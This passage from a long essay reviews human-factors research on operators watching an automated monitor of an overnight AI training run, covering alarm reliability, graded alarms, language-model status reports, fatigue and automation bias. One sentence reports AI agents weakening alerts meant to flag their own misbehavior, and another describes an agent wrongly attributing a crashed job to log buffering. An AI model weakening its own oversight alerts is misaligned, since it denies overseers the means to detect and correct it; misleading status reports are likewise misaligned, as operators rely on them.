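So each response follows the accuracy of its own signal, as the standard account predicts. But the meta-analysis did not test whether false alarms also reduce reliance, and there is evidence that they do. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied both predictive values to see whether the two responses were independent. Schuler lists their study among those in which false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, possibly because people notice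 false alarms more than misses, so a run of them may lower people's opinion of the whole system. A team that lowers the alarm threshold to avoid missing a fault therefore cannot assume that only compliance will fall.

Schuler also describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which participants' blind compliance fell by roughly 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. Per percentage point, misses had about four times the effect of false alarms. But the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the relative increase in errors, the two effects are about the same size.

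These experiments gave people many short trials, often with feedback after each one. An operator who sleeps through a fault the monitor missed may not learn about it until morning, and may never learn about one that cleared by itself. On a real watch, misses may therefore reduce operators' reliance on the monitor more slowly than in the laboratory, and operators would then trust its silence for longer than they should.

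### What silence can mean

When a monitor stays silent, there may be no fault, or it may have missed one. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) used a simulated threat detector that, in its less reliable setting, stayed silent on 26 of 50 trials. A threat was present in two of those 26 trials.

Silence can also mean that the monitor has stopped working or that its message never arrived. If the monitor only sends alarms, the operator cannot tell any of these from a healthy run. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened alerts meant to flag their misbehavior.

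If the monitor reports on a schedule, the operator can notice a missing report and treat it as evidence of a fault. How strong that evidence is depends on what the monitor shares with the run. Suppose both are on the same machine, 30% of faults stop both, and 0.1% of reports from healthy runs go missing. As in the earlier example, the chance of a fault at any given report is 0.1%. Out of 100,000 scheduled reports, 100 would be due during a fault, and 30 of those would be missing. About 100 of the other 99,900 would also be missing. About 23% of missing reports (30 out of 130) would therefore come from a faulty run, nearly ten times the 2.4% for an unclear report in the earlier example.

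If the monitor is on a separate machine that a fault in the run cannot affect, a missing report leaves the chance of a fault at 0.1%. The team still cannot see how the run is doing, though, and has to restore monitoring before that chance builds up. In both cases, someone has to notice the gap. A simple timer on a third machine can phone the operator when two reports in a row fail to arrive. The timer should not depend on the monitor, because a failure of the monitor could then stop the timer too.

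### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "caution" and "warning", each for a different chance that something is wrong. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, when a two-state alarm is often false, operators either ignore it, which harms safety, or check every alarm, which takes time from their other work. Graded levels are meant to solve this problem by letting operators check a caution and act at once on a warning.

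In most of the studies that Du and colleagues reviewed, people trusted and followed an alert more when it indicated a higher likelihood. In one exception, participants looked for submarines in simulated sonar returns, and a display of how likely each return was to be a target did not make them better at telling targets from noise (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms). Schuler adds that the display did change where they looked and how readily they called something a target (their criterion). A rule agreed in advance works in much the same way, changing the criterion but not sensitivity.

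A separate alarm level is useful only if it calls for a separate action. Operators may treat the two lower levels of a four-level alarm alike and the two upper levels alike, in which case it works as a two-state alarm.

Schuler presents a model, proposed by his supervisor, that shows when a level should change what the operator does. Applied to the earlier stopping calculation, in which stopping costs (1 − p)S on average and running on costs pL, it adds a third option, a check that costs k and always reveals the truth. Checking is the cheapest option when

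k/L < p < 1 − k/S.

If continuing to run with a fault costs a hundred times as much as a needless stop, and a check costs a tenth as much as a needless stop, the operator should check whenever the chance of a fault is between 0.1% and 90%. Adding a level to the monitor's report to separate a 2% chance from a 5% chance would not change what the operator should do, because both call for a check. Separating either from a 95% chance would be useful, because at 95% the operator should stop without checking. Real checks can be wrong, and they take time while damage builds up, so the true range is narrower.

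### Percentages

A monitor can also give a percentage, and it matters what the percentage measures. Du and colleagues had 60 students keep a drifting circle on target while a detector helped them look for threats in photographs. The students had to leave the tracking display to check the photographs. One group knew how often the detector was right overall, another knew how often its alarms and its all-clears were right (its positive and negative predictive values), and another knew what share of threats and of threat-free cases it identified correctly.

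When the detector was less reliable, it was right 92% of the time when it gave no alarm. Students who knew the predictive values accepted the absence of an alarm without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the detection rates. Compliance with alarms did not differ significantly between the groups. The students checked alarms much more often than the predictive values warranted, and some said the tracking task was boring.

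Detection rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with how common the problem is. In an example from the same paper, an airport scanner correctly identifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, the scanner raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 that contain a threat and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. Likewise, an AI monitor advertised as "95% accurate" could be wrong about most of the faults it reports.

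Counts seem easier to use than probabilities. Schuler describes a study in which 48 physicians were asked how likely a patient was to be ill after a positive test. They were right 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with counts. For the training run, "of the last 80 reports like this, 2 came from a failed run" would be a good format if the team has the records to support it.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from showing a confidence figure for each recommendation. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid that recommended a course. Half of them also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. These students followed its turn recommendations 75.3% of the time, against 72.2% for the others, which was not a significant difference. The figure did not improve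 safety or trust either. When the aid was wrong, students who could see its confidence followed it 60.6% of the time and the others 51.3%. That difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that the percentage helped students catch errors.

There are several possible explanations. The displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's true accuracy ranged from about 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest, so the students saw smaller differences than really existed. Every displayed figure was also above 50%, so the students never had a reason, based on the figure alone, to do the opposite of what the aid recommended. They also received a score after each trial and could learn from it when the aid was unreliable. Across both groups, compliance fell from 80.6% on the easiest problems to 64.3% on the hardest.

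An operator who gets little feedback might benefit more from a confidence figure than these students did. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which showing people more about how an aid works generally improved accuracy, so their result does not rule out a benefit elsewhere. But a team should not assume that adding "confidence: 72%" to a report will change what anyone does. The figure is more likely to affect what operators do if it determines which line of the rule applies.

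### Showing the reasons

Another option is to show the operator how the monitor reached its conclusion. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. They followed correct advice to break one of those rules 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. This suggests that an explanation before the watch can help, but the figures come from separate experiments, and the researchers had also changed how the aid worked.

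Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of them. Everyone saw how the aid rated each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards it had taken into account and how much each one changed the rating, so they could spot an omission or a wrong figure.

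With the fuller display, people made faster and more accurate decisions and reported a lower workload. They also no longer rejected more good advice from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid. But they still accepted more bad advice from the 90% aid, and the display did not reduce this difference. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may check a reliable aid less, so they could miss the evidence on the display.

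This result is a problem for overnight monitoring, because a monitor that has been right for a week resembles the 90% aid. Better evidence in the report will probably help an operator who is already suspicious, but one who is inclined to accept "probably healthy" needs a rule requiring a specific check, such as opening the raw log.

### When a language model writes the report

Unlike an alarm, a language model can explain why it is unsure. It can give the age of the log, point out that two sources conflict and name the next check. But it can also suggest a harmless cause that the evidence does not support. In the *ResearchGym* case, the agent attributed a stuck log to buffering when the job had crashed. A crash and a slow disk both produce a stale log, so a plausible account of the slow disk makes the log seem normal without adding any evidence.

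Teams can require the monitor to include a test with every harmless explanation it offers. For example, it could report, "The log may be buffering. If so, new entries should appear by 2:35," so that the operator can check. If no entries appear by then, the explanation has failed, and the monitor should not be allowed to replace it with another.

The wording of a report can also mislead. A monitor is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely turn out to be true 90% of the time. The same standard applies to words, but "probably" has no fixed value, and a language model may use it for a 60% chance one night and a 97% chance another. Some readers will take it as reassurance and others as a warning.

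Expressing doubt in words can work when the words have defined meanings. An experiment in the 1980s compared two likelihood alarms for people busy with a tracking task. One used colours and the other a synthetic voice to convey a likelihood that the monitoring system had computed. Such alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their attentional load. This supports using a short list of phrases, each tied to a stated range of likelihood. It is much weaker evidence about free prose, where the model's choice of words may be arbitrary.

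Checking a monitor's calibration takes more data than one run provides. In the earlier example, two weeks produced about 41 unclear reports, and only one came from a faulty run. Those are too few reports to tell whether "probably healthy" is right 90% or 99% of the time. A team could instead feed the monitor saved logs from past runs, including many failures, and count how often each phrase was right.

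Operators also need to be able to learn which parts of a report to trust. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes with help from aids of differing reliability. An aid's reliability had less influence on their performance when the researchers mixed the aids at random than when they presented them in separate sessions. Sorting shapes takes a second or two, so the comparison with reading a status report is loose. Still, the result is a reason to keep measured facts, such as the age of the log, separate from the model's guesses.

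### What a narrow assignment leaves out

A report can also be accurate and leave out the most important fact. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether language models mention dangers outside their assigned task. The main test used 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated critical finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models included the critical finding almost every time when asked for all clinically significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

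Models could do the assigned task well and still omit the critical finding. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases but left out the critical finding in 80%. More capable models did not always do better. In a smaller test, GPT-5 omitted the finding from every valid response to the narrow instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 included it in 83% to 96% of cases.

Shin accepts the objection that the models were only following instructions, but argues that people miss things for the same reason, as when radiologists searching for nodules overlook a picture of a gorilla on the scan. The cause makes little difference to the person on call. A monitor told to report whether the training run is still going may not mention that the disk will be full in an hour.

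The study is limited because Shin generated the cases from templates and used language models to judge the responses, and newer models may behave differently. But a team can easily copy the method by giving its monitor the same logs with a narrow instruction and then an open one, and comparing the reports.

Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model reviewed the original case and the first model's report, then flagged anything critical the report had left out. It recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. In another 24 cases with no second danger, it raised three false alerts. At that rate, reviewing all 2,016 reports from the training run would produce about 250 false alerts, far too many for one person on call. A review every six hours would produce about seven. But an omitted danger could then go unmentioned for up to six hours, so the team should put any danger that develops faster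 than that in the monitor's main instructions.

### A poor report and a better one

The experiments support a report that separates evidence from opinion and leads directly to an action. Ordinary software should calculate the age of the data and match it to the team's list of triggers, because neither task requires a language model and both must give the same result every time. The language model can then describe what remains unknown. The report should omit the model's overall opinion of the run's health, since the rule requires the same action regardless.

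The table shows two versions of report 1,203, which arrived at 2:30 a.m. Both use the same readings. Nobody appears to have tested this exact format, so a team should try it on its own operators before relying on it.

| Part of the report | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| State | "The run appears healthy." | "Progress not confirmed." |
| Evidence | "Processor use is strong and memory looks good." | "At 2:29 a.m. the processors were busy and memory use was normal. Neither reading shows that steps are finishing." |
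| Age of data | "Log output is slightly delayed." | "Newest log entry: 1:50 a.m., 40 minutes old." |
| What is unknown | "The log is probably just slow to write." | "Whether any step has finished since 1:50 a.m." |
| Rule | "No action needed at this time." | "Log more than 20 minutes old: open the raw log once. Pause the run by 2:50 a.m. unless the log shows a newly completed step." |

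## Fatigue and alert load over a long watch

Even when a report is clear, the person on call may not be fit to act on it by 2:30 a.m. on the ninth night of the fourteen-day run. Four factors could contribute. *Time on task* is how long someone has been watching without a break. *Time awake* is how long it has been since they last slept. *Time of day* matters because alertness follows a daily (circadian) rhythm and is low in the early morning, even in people who have slept well. *Alert load* is the number of times the monitor has alerted them, on this night and the nights before.

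An engineer woken by report 1,203 at 2:30 a.m. has spent almost no time on task, but the hour is bad for alertness and their sleep may have been broken on several of the past eight nights. An engineer who has sat at the dashboard since 10 p.m. has had no broken sleep, but has spent four and a half hours on task and may have been awake since the previous morning. A break would help only the engineer at the dashboard. Experiments often change two of these factors at once, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one.

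### The vigilance decrement

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows. Researchers disagree about its cause.

One explanation is that watching is hard work because the watcher has to keep paying attention while almost nothing happens, and the ability to do so declines. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues draw on this view in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, where they suggest that tired operators may switch to active checking because passive watching is so demanding.

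Boredom is an alternative explanation to exhaustion. A review by Harrison and Horne (2000), *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, describes experiments in which sleep-deprived people got worse at a simple test sooner if the test was more tedious. After one night without sleep, performance on a well-rehearsed ten-minute reaction test fell within the first five minutes. Sleep loss had much less effect when experimenters paid people, told them their results or presented the signals faster. Faster signals ought to exhaust a watcher sooner, so the smaller effect favours boredom as the explanation. Exhaustion is still possible, because someone with little capacity left might manage a short burst of effort for money.

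A watcher may also come to expect no signals, even though their ability to detect them hasn't declined. In signal detection terms, the criterion for reporting a signal rises while sensitivity stays the same. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who search images for rare targets tend to stop searching too early.

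Each explanation suggests a different remedy: shorter watches for exhaustion, more to do for boredom, and a fixed trigger for a response threshold that has drifted.

Supervising a machine can make people drowsy quickly. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, put 60 people in a driving simulator. Half drove by hand and half supervised a car that drove itself, while trained raters judged their sleepiness from their faces. Among people who had slept normally, those supervising reached intermediate fatigue after about 35 minutes. The manual drivers never got beyond light fatigue on average. People who had slept for about five hours became drowsy sooner, but they drove in the evening and the others during the day, so time of day may explain part of that difference.

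The monitor produces only three or four reports in 35 minutes, so overnight a team should rely on an alarm rather than on someone noticing a change on a dashboard. In a study by Clegg and colleagues, people who were given a conspicuous alarm for every fault took their first step towards a diagnosis after 6.7 seconds at 5 a.m. and 6.8 seconds at 5 p.m.

### A wrong diagnosis after twenty hours awake

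In a study of 32 engineering students, participants relied less on an automated aid when they were tired.

The students supervised a simulated life-support plant that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on and a clock started. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the sixty-second repair. A decision aid named the fault for every student. For half of them, it also carried out the necessary steps once the student confirmed them, while the others did those steps themselves. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers knew what each student had looked at.

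After four hours of training and a test, each student worked two sessions a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the student had been awake for more than 20 hours. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults it handled in the first session and the first 18 in the second, then gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session's fourth block. The order of the sessions varied, so 16 students saw this error during the day and 16 saw it at night.

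Seven of the 16 students in the daytime group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 in the night group. If the eight errors had been distributed among the 32 students by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The result is fairly convincing, but it rests on a single event per student.

The students also checked more at night. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Among those who encountered the error by day, the seven who followed it had looked at an average of 61.5% of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had looked at all of them.

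This extra care had drawbacks. The students rated their effort higher at night and were slower to click on a communication icon, a side task, although they recorded carbon dioxide levels as reliably as by day. While the more automated aid was running, students using it diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day. But when they had to return to manual control in the last block, they slowed down more at night than students with the simpler aid. The theory of compensatory control can explain much of this. It holds that people under strain protect their performance on the task they consider most important by putting more effort into it, and let their performance on other tasks decline.

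For the students, checking the aid was part of the most important task. The researchers warned them it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. An engineer on call may have had no such warning, and may care most about getting back to sleep. The plant also produced a fault about every seven minutes, so the students had little time to get bored. In the night session, the students had been awake a long time and it was also early in the morning, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made them more careful.

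### Five in the morning after a night's sleep

Clegg and colleagues studied the effect of time of day without keeping anyone awake. Forty-nine people ran a similar plant simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to confirm the aid's first wrong advice than they had taken with correct advice, while the 5 p.m. group took no more than before.

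However, the extra checking did not produce better repairs. When the aid first failed, people got an average of only 17% of their repair orders right, and the groups did not differ significantly. They had less than an hour's training on the plant, compared with four hours in the sleep-loss experiment, so they may not have known what the readings meant. Similarly, an operator who opens the raw log at night will gain little from it without knowing what a completed training step looks like.

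In a separate test, 47 people kept a moving target on track while managing fuel pumps, answering radio calls and watching for warning lights. They did almost everything as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m., but their detection of a red light fell from 85% to 64%. The drop appeared only when the tracking was most difficult. In earlier research, people had rated this monitoring as boring and unimportant. An engineer who is busy with another system could miss a status report in much the same way.

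The effects of time of day and time awake can also compound each other. Clegg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which sleep loss did about three times as much harm to performance during the body's night as during its day. This may be why the early hour alone had such small effects in their own experiment.

### Confidence after a night without sleep

Smith and colleagues tested 36 military personnel, formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats, on a simulation of their own job. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched four times, three of those times with an aid that circled possible targets and was sometimes wrong.

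With the aid, the operators found 79% of the main targets when they were alert and 78% after a night without sleep. They accepted 27% of the aid's false cues when alert and 23% at the end. There was no sign that fatigue made them more likely to accept false cues.

But participants' average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. Their trust in the aid fell, although it performed no worse and they used it much as before. If a rule lets an operator skip the pause when "confident" that the run is healthy, it may offer less protection as the night goes on. The earlier list of triggers avoids this problem because its exceptions depend on a newly completed step.

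The aid probably did little to keep performance steady. It had not improved detection when the operators were alert, and they never searched without it when they were tired. The researchers had previously found that operators also kept up their performance without an aid. The researchers attributed the result to expertise and learning. Learning could also have hidden some harm from fatigue, because the operators were always most tired in the last session.

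### Hand-washing over a twelve-hour shift

The results of these experiments are fairly hopeful, but people do come to follow routine rules at work less closely over time, and no session lasted more than about four hours. The participants also knew that researchers were testing them.

Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Using a regression, they estimated that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the average compliance rates as 42.6% in the first hour and 34.8% in the last, a slightly smaller fall of 7.8 points.

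Compliance fell further when work was more intense and when people had worked more hours in the previous week. Longer breaks between shifts helped slightly. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, an extra twelve hours off was associated with a 1.3% increase in the odds that a caregiver would comply. That would raise compliance in the last hour of a shift from 34.8% to about 35.1%.

The study shows more clearly that compliance falls during a shift than why it falls, because time on task and time awake both increase and tasks accumulate as the shift goes on. It is still the best evidence here on whether people keep a standing rule, since it measured what they did on an ordinary day at work.

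### Why care increased in one setting and fell in another

In the plant simulation, an alarm sounded for every fault, and the students had a recent, explicit warning to check the aid. They had few other duties, and the plant was still fairly new to them. In the hospitals, no alarm sounded when caregivers skipped cleaning their hands. Each caregiver had an average of about 3,300 occasions to clean their hands during the study, usually with a patient waiting and no visible consequence if they didn't.

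Dai told The Pharmaceutical Journal that caregivers may see hand-washing as a lower-priority task. This fits well with the other results, in which the 5 a.m. group missed the red light when tracking was hard and the sleep-deprived students were slow to click on the icon, but both groups kept checking the plant. On this account, fatigue first affects whatever people rank lowest, and the priority of the same check can vary by setting. The account is plausible, but these studies differ too much to confirm it. A good test would give tired people the same rule with and without an alarm, a warning and a competing task.

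Harrison and Horne's review suggests that people who have lost a night's sleep can usually still do complex tasks if the tasks follow rules and hold their interest, but that performance suffers if the tasks become dull with repetition.

Operators should follow a rule agreed in advance quite well the first time they use it at night, because applying a stated rule to stated facts is the kind of thinking that sleep loss affects least. By the fourteenth unclear report, following the rule may have become a routine step that is easy to skip, like hand-washing. A team can counter this by making the alert conspicuous and putting the rule in it, so that the operator doesn't have to remember an instruction from two weeks ago. It can also keep unnecessary alerts to a minimum, so that operators don't use the rule often enough for it to become routine.

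### Failing to take in new information

Sleep loss does more damage when the situation changes and people have to revise a decision. In an experiment by Harrison and Horne, people played a marketing game that became harder as it went on. After 36 hours awake, players relied increasingly on decisions that had worked earlier, and ended up insolvent or nearly so. They did as well as ever on a test of critical reasoning, so they could still understand written information, but they had trouble using it to revise their decisions.

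Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, isolated this problem in a simpler task. Washington State University, where most of the researchers work, describes the experiment in *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*. Twenty-six adults lived in a laboratory for six days, and half went without sleep for 62 hours. They saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. Responding earned a pretend reward for some numbers and a loss for others, and people had to learn which were which. Both groups began to pick the right numbers.

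The researchers then reversed the rewards without telling the participants. Rested people caught on after seeing 8 to 16 numbers, but sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

The sleep-deprived participants may have missed the feedback because their attention lapsed, but this does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, researchers hid some of the information from rested people doing a similar task, and no version of the task reproduced the effects of sleep loss. Making a report easier to notice may therefore not be enough to get a sleep-deprived operator to act on it.

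Few on-call engineers will have been awake for 62 hours, and they have minutes to decide rather than fractions of a second. It is unclear how much sleep loss causes the problem. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports an effect after eight hours of sleep deprivation. If this means eight hours after waking, most people would have the problem by mid-afternoon, so the result needs to be replicated before a team plans around it. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that repeated short nights may produce a milder form, in which people still respond to rewards but put less effort into combining feedback over time. This is closer to the situation of someone who has had several broken nights.

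An operator who has already got up for several needless alerts has learned that going back to sleep works. Report 1,204 might then show that the log is fifty minutes old. That should change the operator's mind if the earlier report didn't, but sleep loss could make the change harder. Harrison and Horne also cite evidence that sleep-deprived people are less discriminating with ambiguous material and more easily swayed by leading remarks, and "the run is probably healthy" is a leading remark.

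The rule can reduce the need for this kind of revision. If an operator decides not to pause, that decision could expire after twenty minutes, and the alarm could then prompt the operator to check the log again. If the log still shows no progress, the software could phone someone else, who has no earlier decision to defend.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A rested colleague helps less if everyone on the rota relies on the same source of information. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

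The accident happened about 34 hours after the ship's scheduled departure from Bermuda. The autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. When the receiver lost its satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and becomes less accurate as wind and current push the ship sideways. The receiver signalled the switch with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. It had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The watch officers knew what the symbols meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

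"DR" was an unclear report. It did not show that the position was wrong, but it meant that satellites no longer confirmed it.

The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from stations on land. The three officers who kept watch in turn during the last afternoon and evening all plotted the ship's hourly positions from GPS. The second officer, who had the final watch, said it was not his practice to check GPS against Loran-C. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he compared them at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the GPS error of at least 15 miles that the captain found at 10:25 p.m. For the rest of the error to build up after 6 p.m., the ship would have had to drift at about three knots. Even a one-mile gap was wider than the 500 metres or so that the navigator expected near the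 US coast.

The crew had other chances to catch the error. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention the glare. At the 8 p.m. handover, he and the second officer discussed traffic, course, speed and position, but not how he had identified the buoy.

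During the final watch, lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master checked the ship's progress on the chart and the radar map, both of which relied on GPS.

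Lack of sleep does not obviously explain this. The watches lasted four hours. The second officer said he had slept about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap, and the chief officer usually slept about eight hours a day. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the second officer's failure to act on the signs, inadequate training, and poor design and procedures. Each officer who took over the watch started from the same wrong position.

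### Staffing the fourteen-day run

None of these studies tested a rota for on-call engineers, so a team has to combine their results with some arithmetic. Shorter shifts limit fatigue but create more handovers. The table is based on an assumed 2% chance that each handover loses an important fact, independently of the others, and on the earlier invented figure of 41 unclear reports in fourteen days.

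| Length of shift | Handovers in the run | Chance that at least one loses an important fact | Unclear reports per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 41 | 56% | about 1 |
| 12 hours | 27 | 42% | about 1.5 |
| 24 hours, asleep at night | 13 | 23% | about 3 |

A delay of a few minutes does little harm to a training run, so a 24-hour on-call shift is probably best if software wakes the operator and a different person takes over each day. Nobody then has to stay awake watching a dashboard. An incubator that could overheat needs someone awake nearby, on short watches with regular breaks and other work to do.

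The number of alerts per person matters as much as the length of the shift. If the rule requires a pause after one unclear report, the monitor will wake someone about fourteen times in the fortnight. Some of those alerts would fall on the same night, so one person covering the whole fortnight would have about nine broken nights if the reports are independent. Three people taking turns would each have about three. On the same assumption, waiting for two unclear reports in a row would avoid nearly all the alerts and help far more than adding people. The team should also count alerts from other systems, because someone covering three such runs under the one-report rule would get up about three times a night on average.

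A short sleep may not fully undo the effects of a night awake. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent three hours in bed. Their reaction times returned to normal, but they still responded more often than normal when they should have held back. Eight hours in bed returned both measures to normal. An engineer who has been up all night may therefore feel sharp after a nap but still be a poor choice for the next night.

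The time limit in the rule has to allow for waking up. People are groggy for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which the fatigue model that Smith and colleagues used includes. Suppose the operator has twenty minutes from the alert. If the first person doesn't answer within five minutes, the software phones a second person, who might need ten minutes to wake up, log in and read the raw log. That leaves five minutes to pause the run, which is exactly how long the earlier rule allows before the operator must call the cluster's administrator, so the schedule has no slack. To add some, a team could phone both people at once, which would wake both, or let the software pause the run if nobody has answered after ten minutes. The team should also measure how long its own people take to respond, because the ten minutes assumed for the second person is a guess.

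The *Royal Majesty* case suggests that handover notes should record how the outgoing person knows each fact. A note might read: "Step 48,210 finished at 9:52 a.m. I saw it in the raw log. The monitor reports that the run saved its progress at 9:30 a.m. I have not checked." The incoming person should then open the raw log before accepting the watch. If the log doesn't show a recently completed step, the state of the run is unconfirmed and the rule applies at once, even if every report on the previous shift looked normal.

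## What operators do when an unclear report arrives

Suppose the alert works, and the operator in the fourteen-day example is awake with report 1,203 on the screen. Under the rule, the operator must pause the run by 2:50 a.m. unless the raw log shows a newly completed step. The operator may still let the run continue, without ever deciding to break the rule, by following the monitor's advice instead of the rule, reading the report as harmless, repeating a check until it passes, or putting off the decision.

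In all four cases, nobody has paused the run by morning. To tell the cases apart, the team should add the commands the operator typed to its record of opened reports and stated reasons.

| How the rule gave way | What the operator does, according to the log | Reason the operator gives |
|---|---|---|
| Took the monitor's advice | Opens the report at 2:31 and never opens the raw log | "Monitor says probably healthy." |
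| Read the report as harmless | Opens the report at 2:31, perhaps glances at a dashboard, then nothing | "Slow disk. It does this." |
| Repeated a check until it passed | Runs the same test at 2:33, 2:36 and 2:40, gets fail, fail, pass, and stops | "Connection is fine." |
| Put off the decision | Opens the reports at 2:31, 2:41 and 2:52 but enters no decision | None, or "Keeping an eye on it." |

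The logs for the top two rows may differ only in the recorded reason, and people are not always right about their own reasons. It is more reliable to compare what an operator does over several nights. An operator who follows the monitor will pause the run when the monitor's assessment is that something is wrong and otherwise leave it alone, while one who has decided that stale logs are harmless will leave it alone either way.

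### Taking the monitor's advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. There were eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, with 100 events in total that required a response.

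Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to do. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The aid caused most of these omission errors, because it was the only difference between the groups. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. About 23% of them followed all six.

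Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the difference between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpit design, although the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the missed events are. If one of them were a crashed training run, five more correct responses would hardly make up for missing it.

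The students underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing about 81% when the actual figure was 94%. Errors were more common among students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The students answered these questions after the trials, so some may have been explaining their mistakes rather than describing what led to them. Still, an operator could know that the monitor is sometimes wrong and go back to bed anyway, because watching the run seems to be the monitor's job.

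This is one reason to use the word "over-reliance" carefully. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that it can misdescribe why people miss what an alerting system does not flag, and so lead to the wrong remedy. They say the favoured responses, training and procedural changes, do not address every cause.

A second experiment in Skitka's report comes closer to testing whether people keep a rule. It used the same kind of flying task with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. Students who were told they must check still followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong directives, or 55%. Those told only that they could check followed 3.84, or 64%, a difference small enough to be chance.

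So an explicit rule, which the students had heard less than an hour before, prevented fewer than half of the commission errors. Displaying "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did having a second person help watch. Separate training that described the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The experiment counted button presses and did not track where students looked, so some may have obeyed the rule, checked the gauge and followed the aid anyway.

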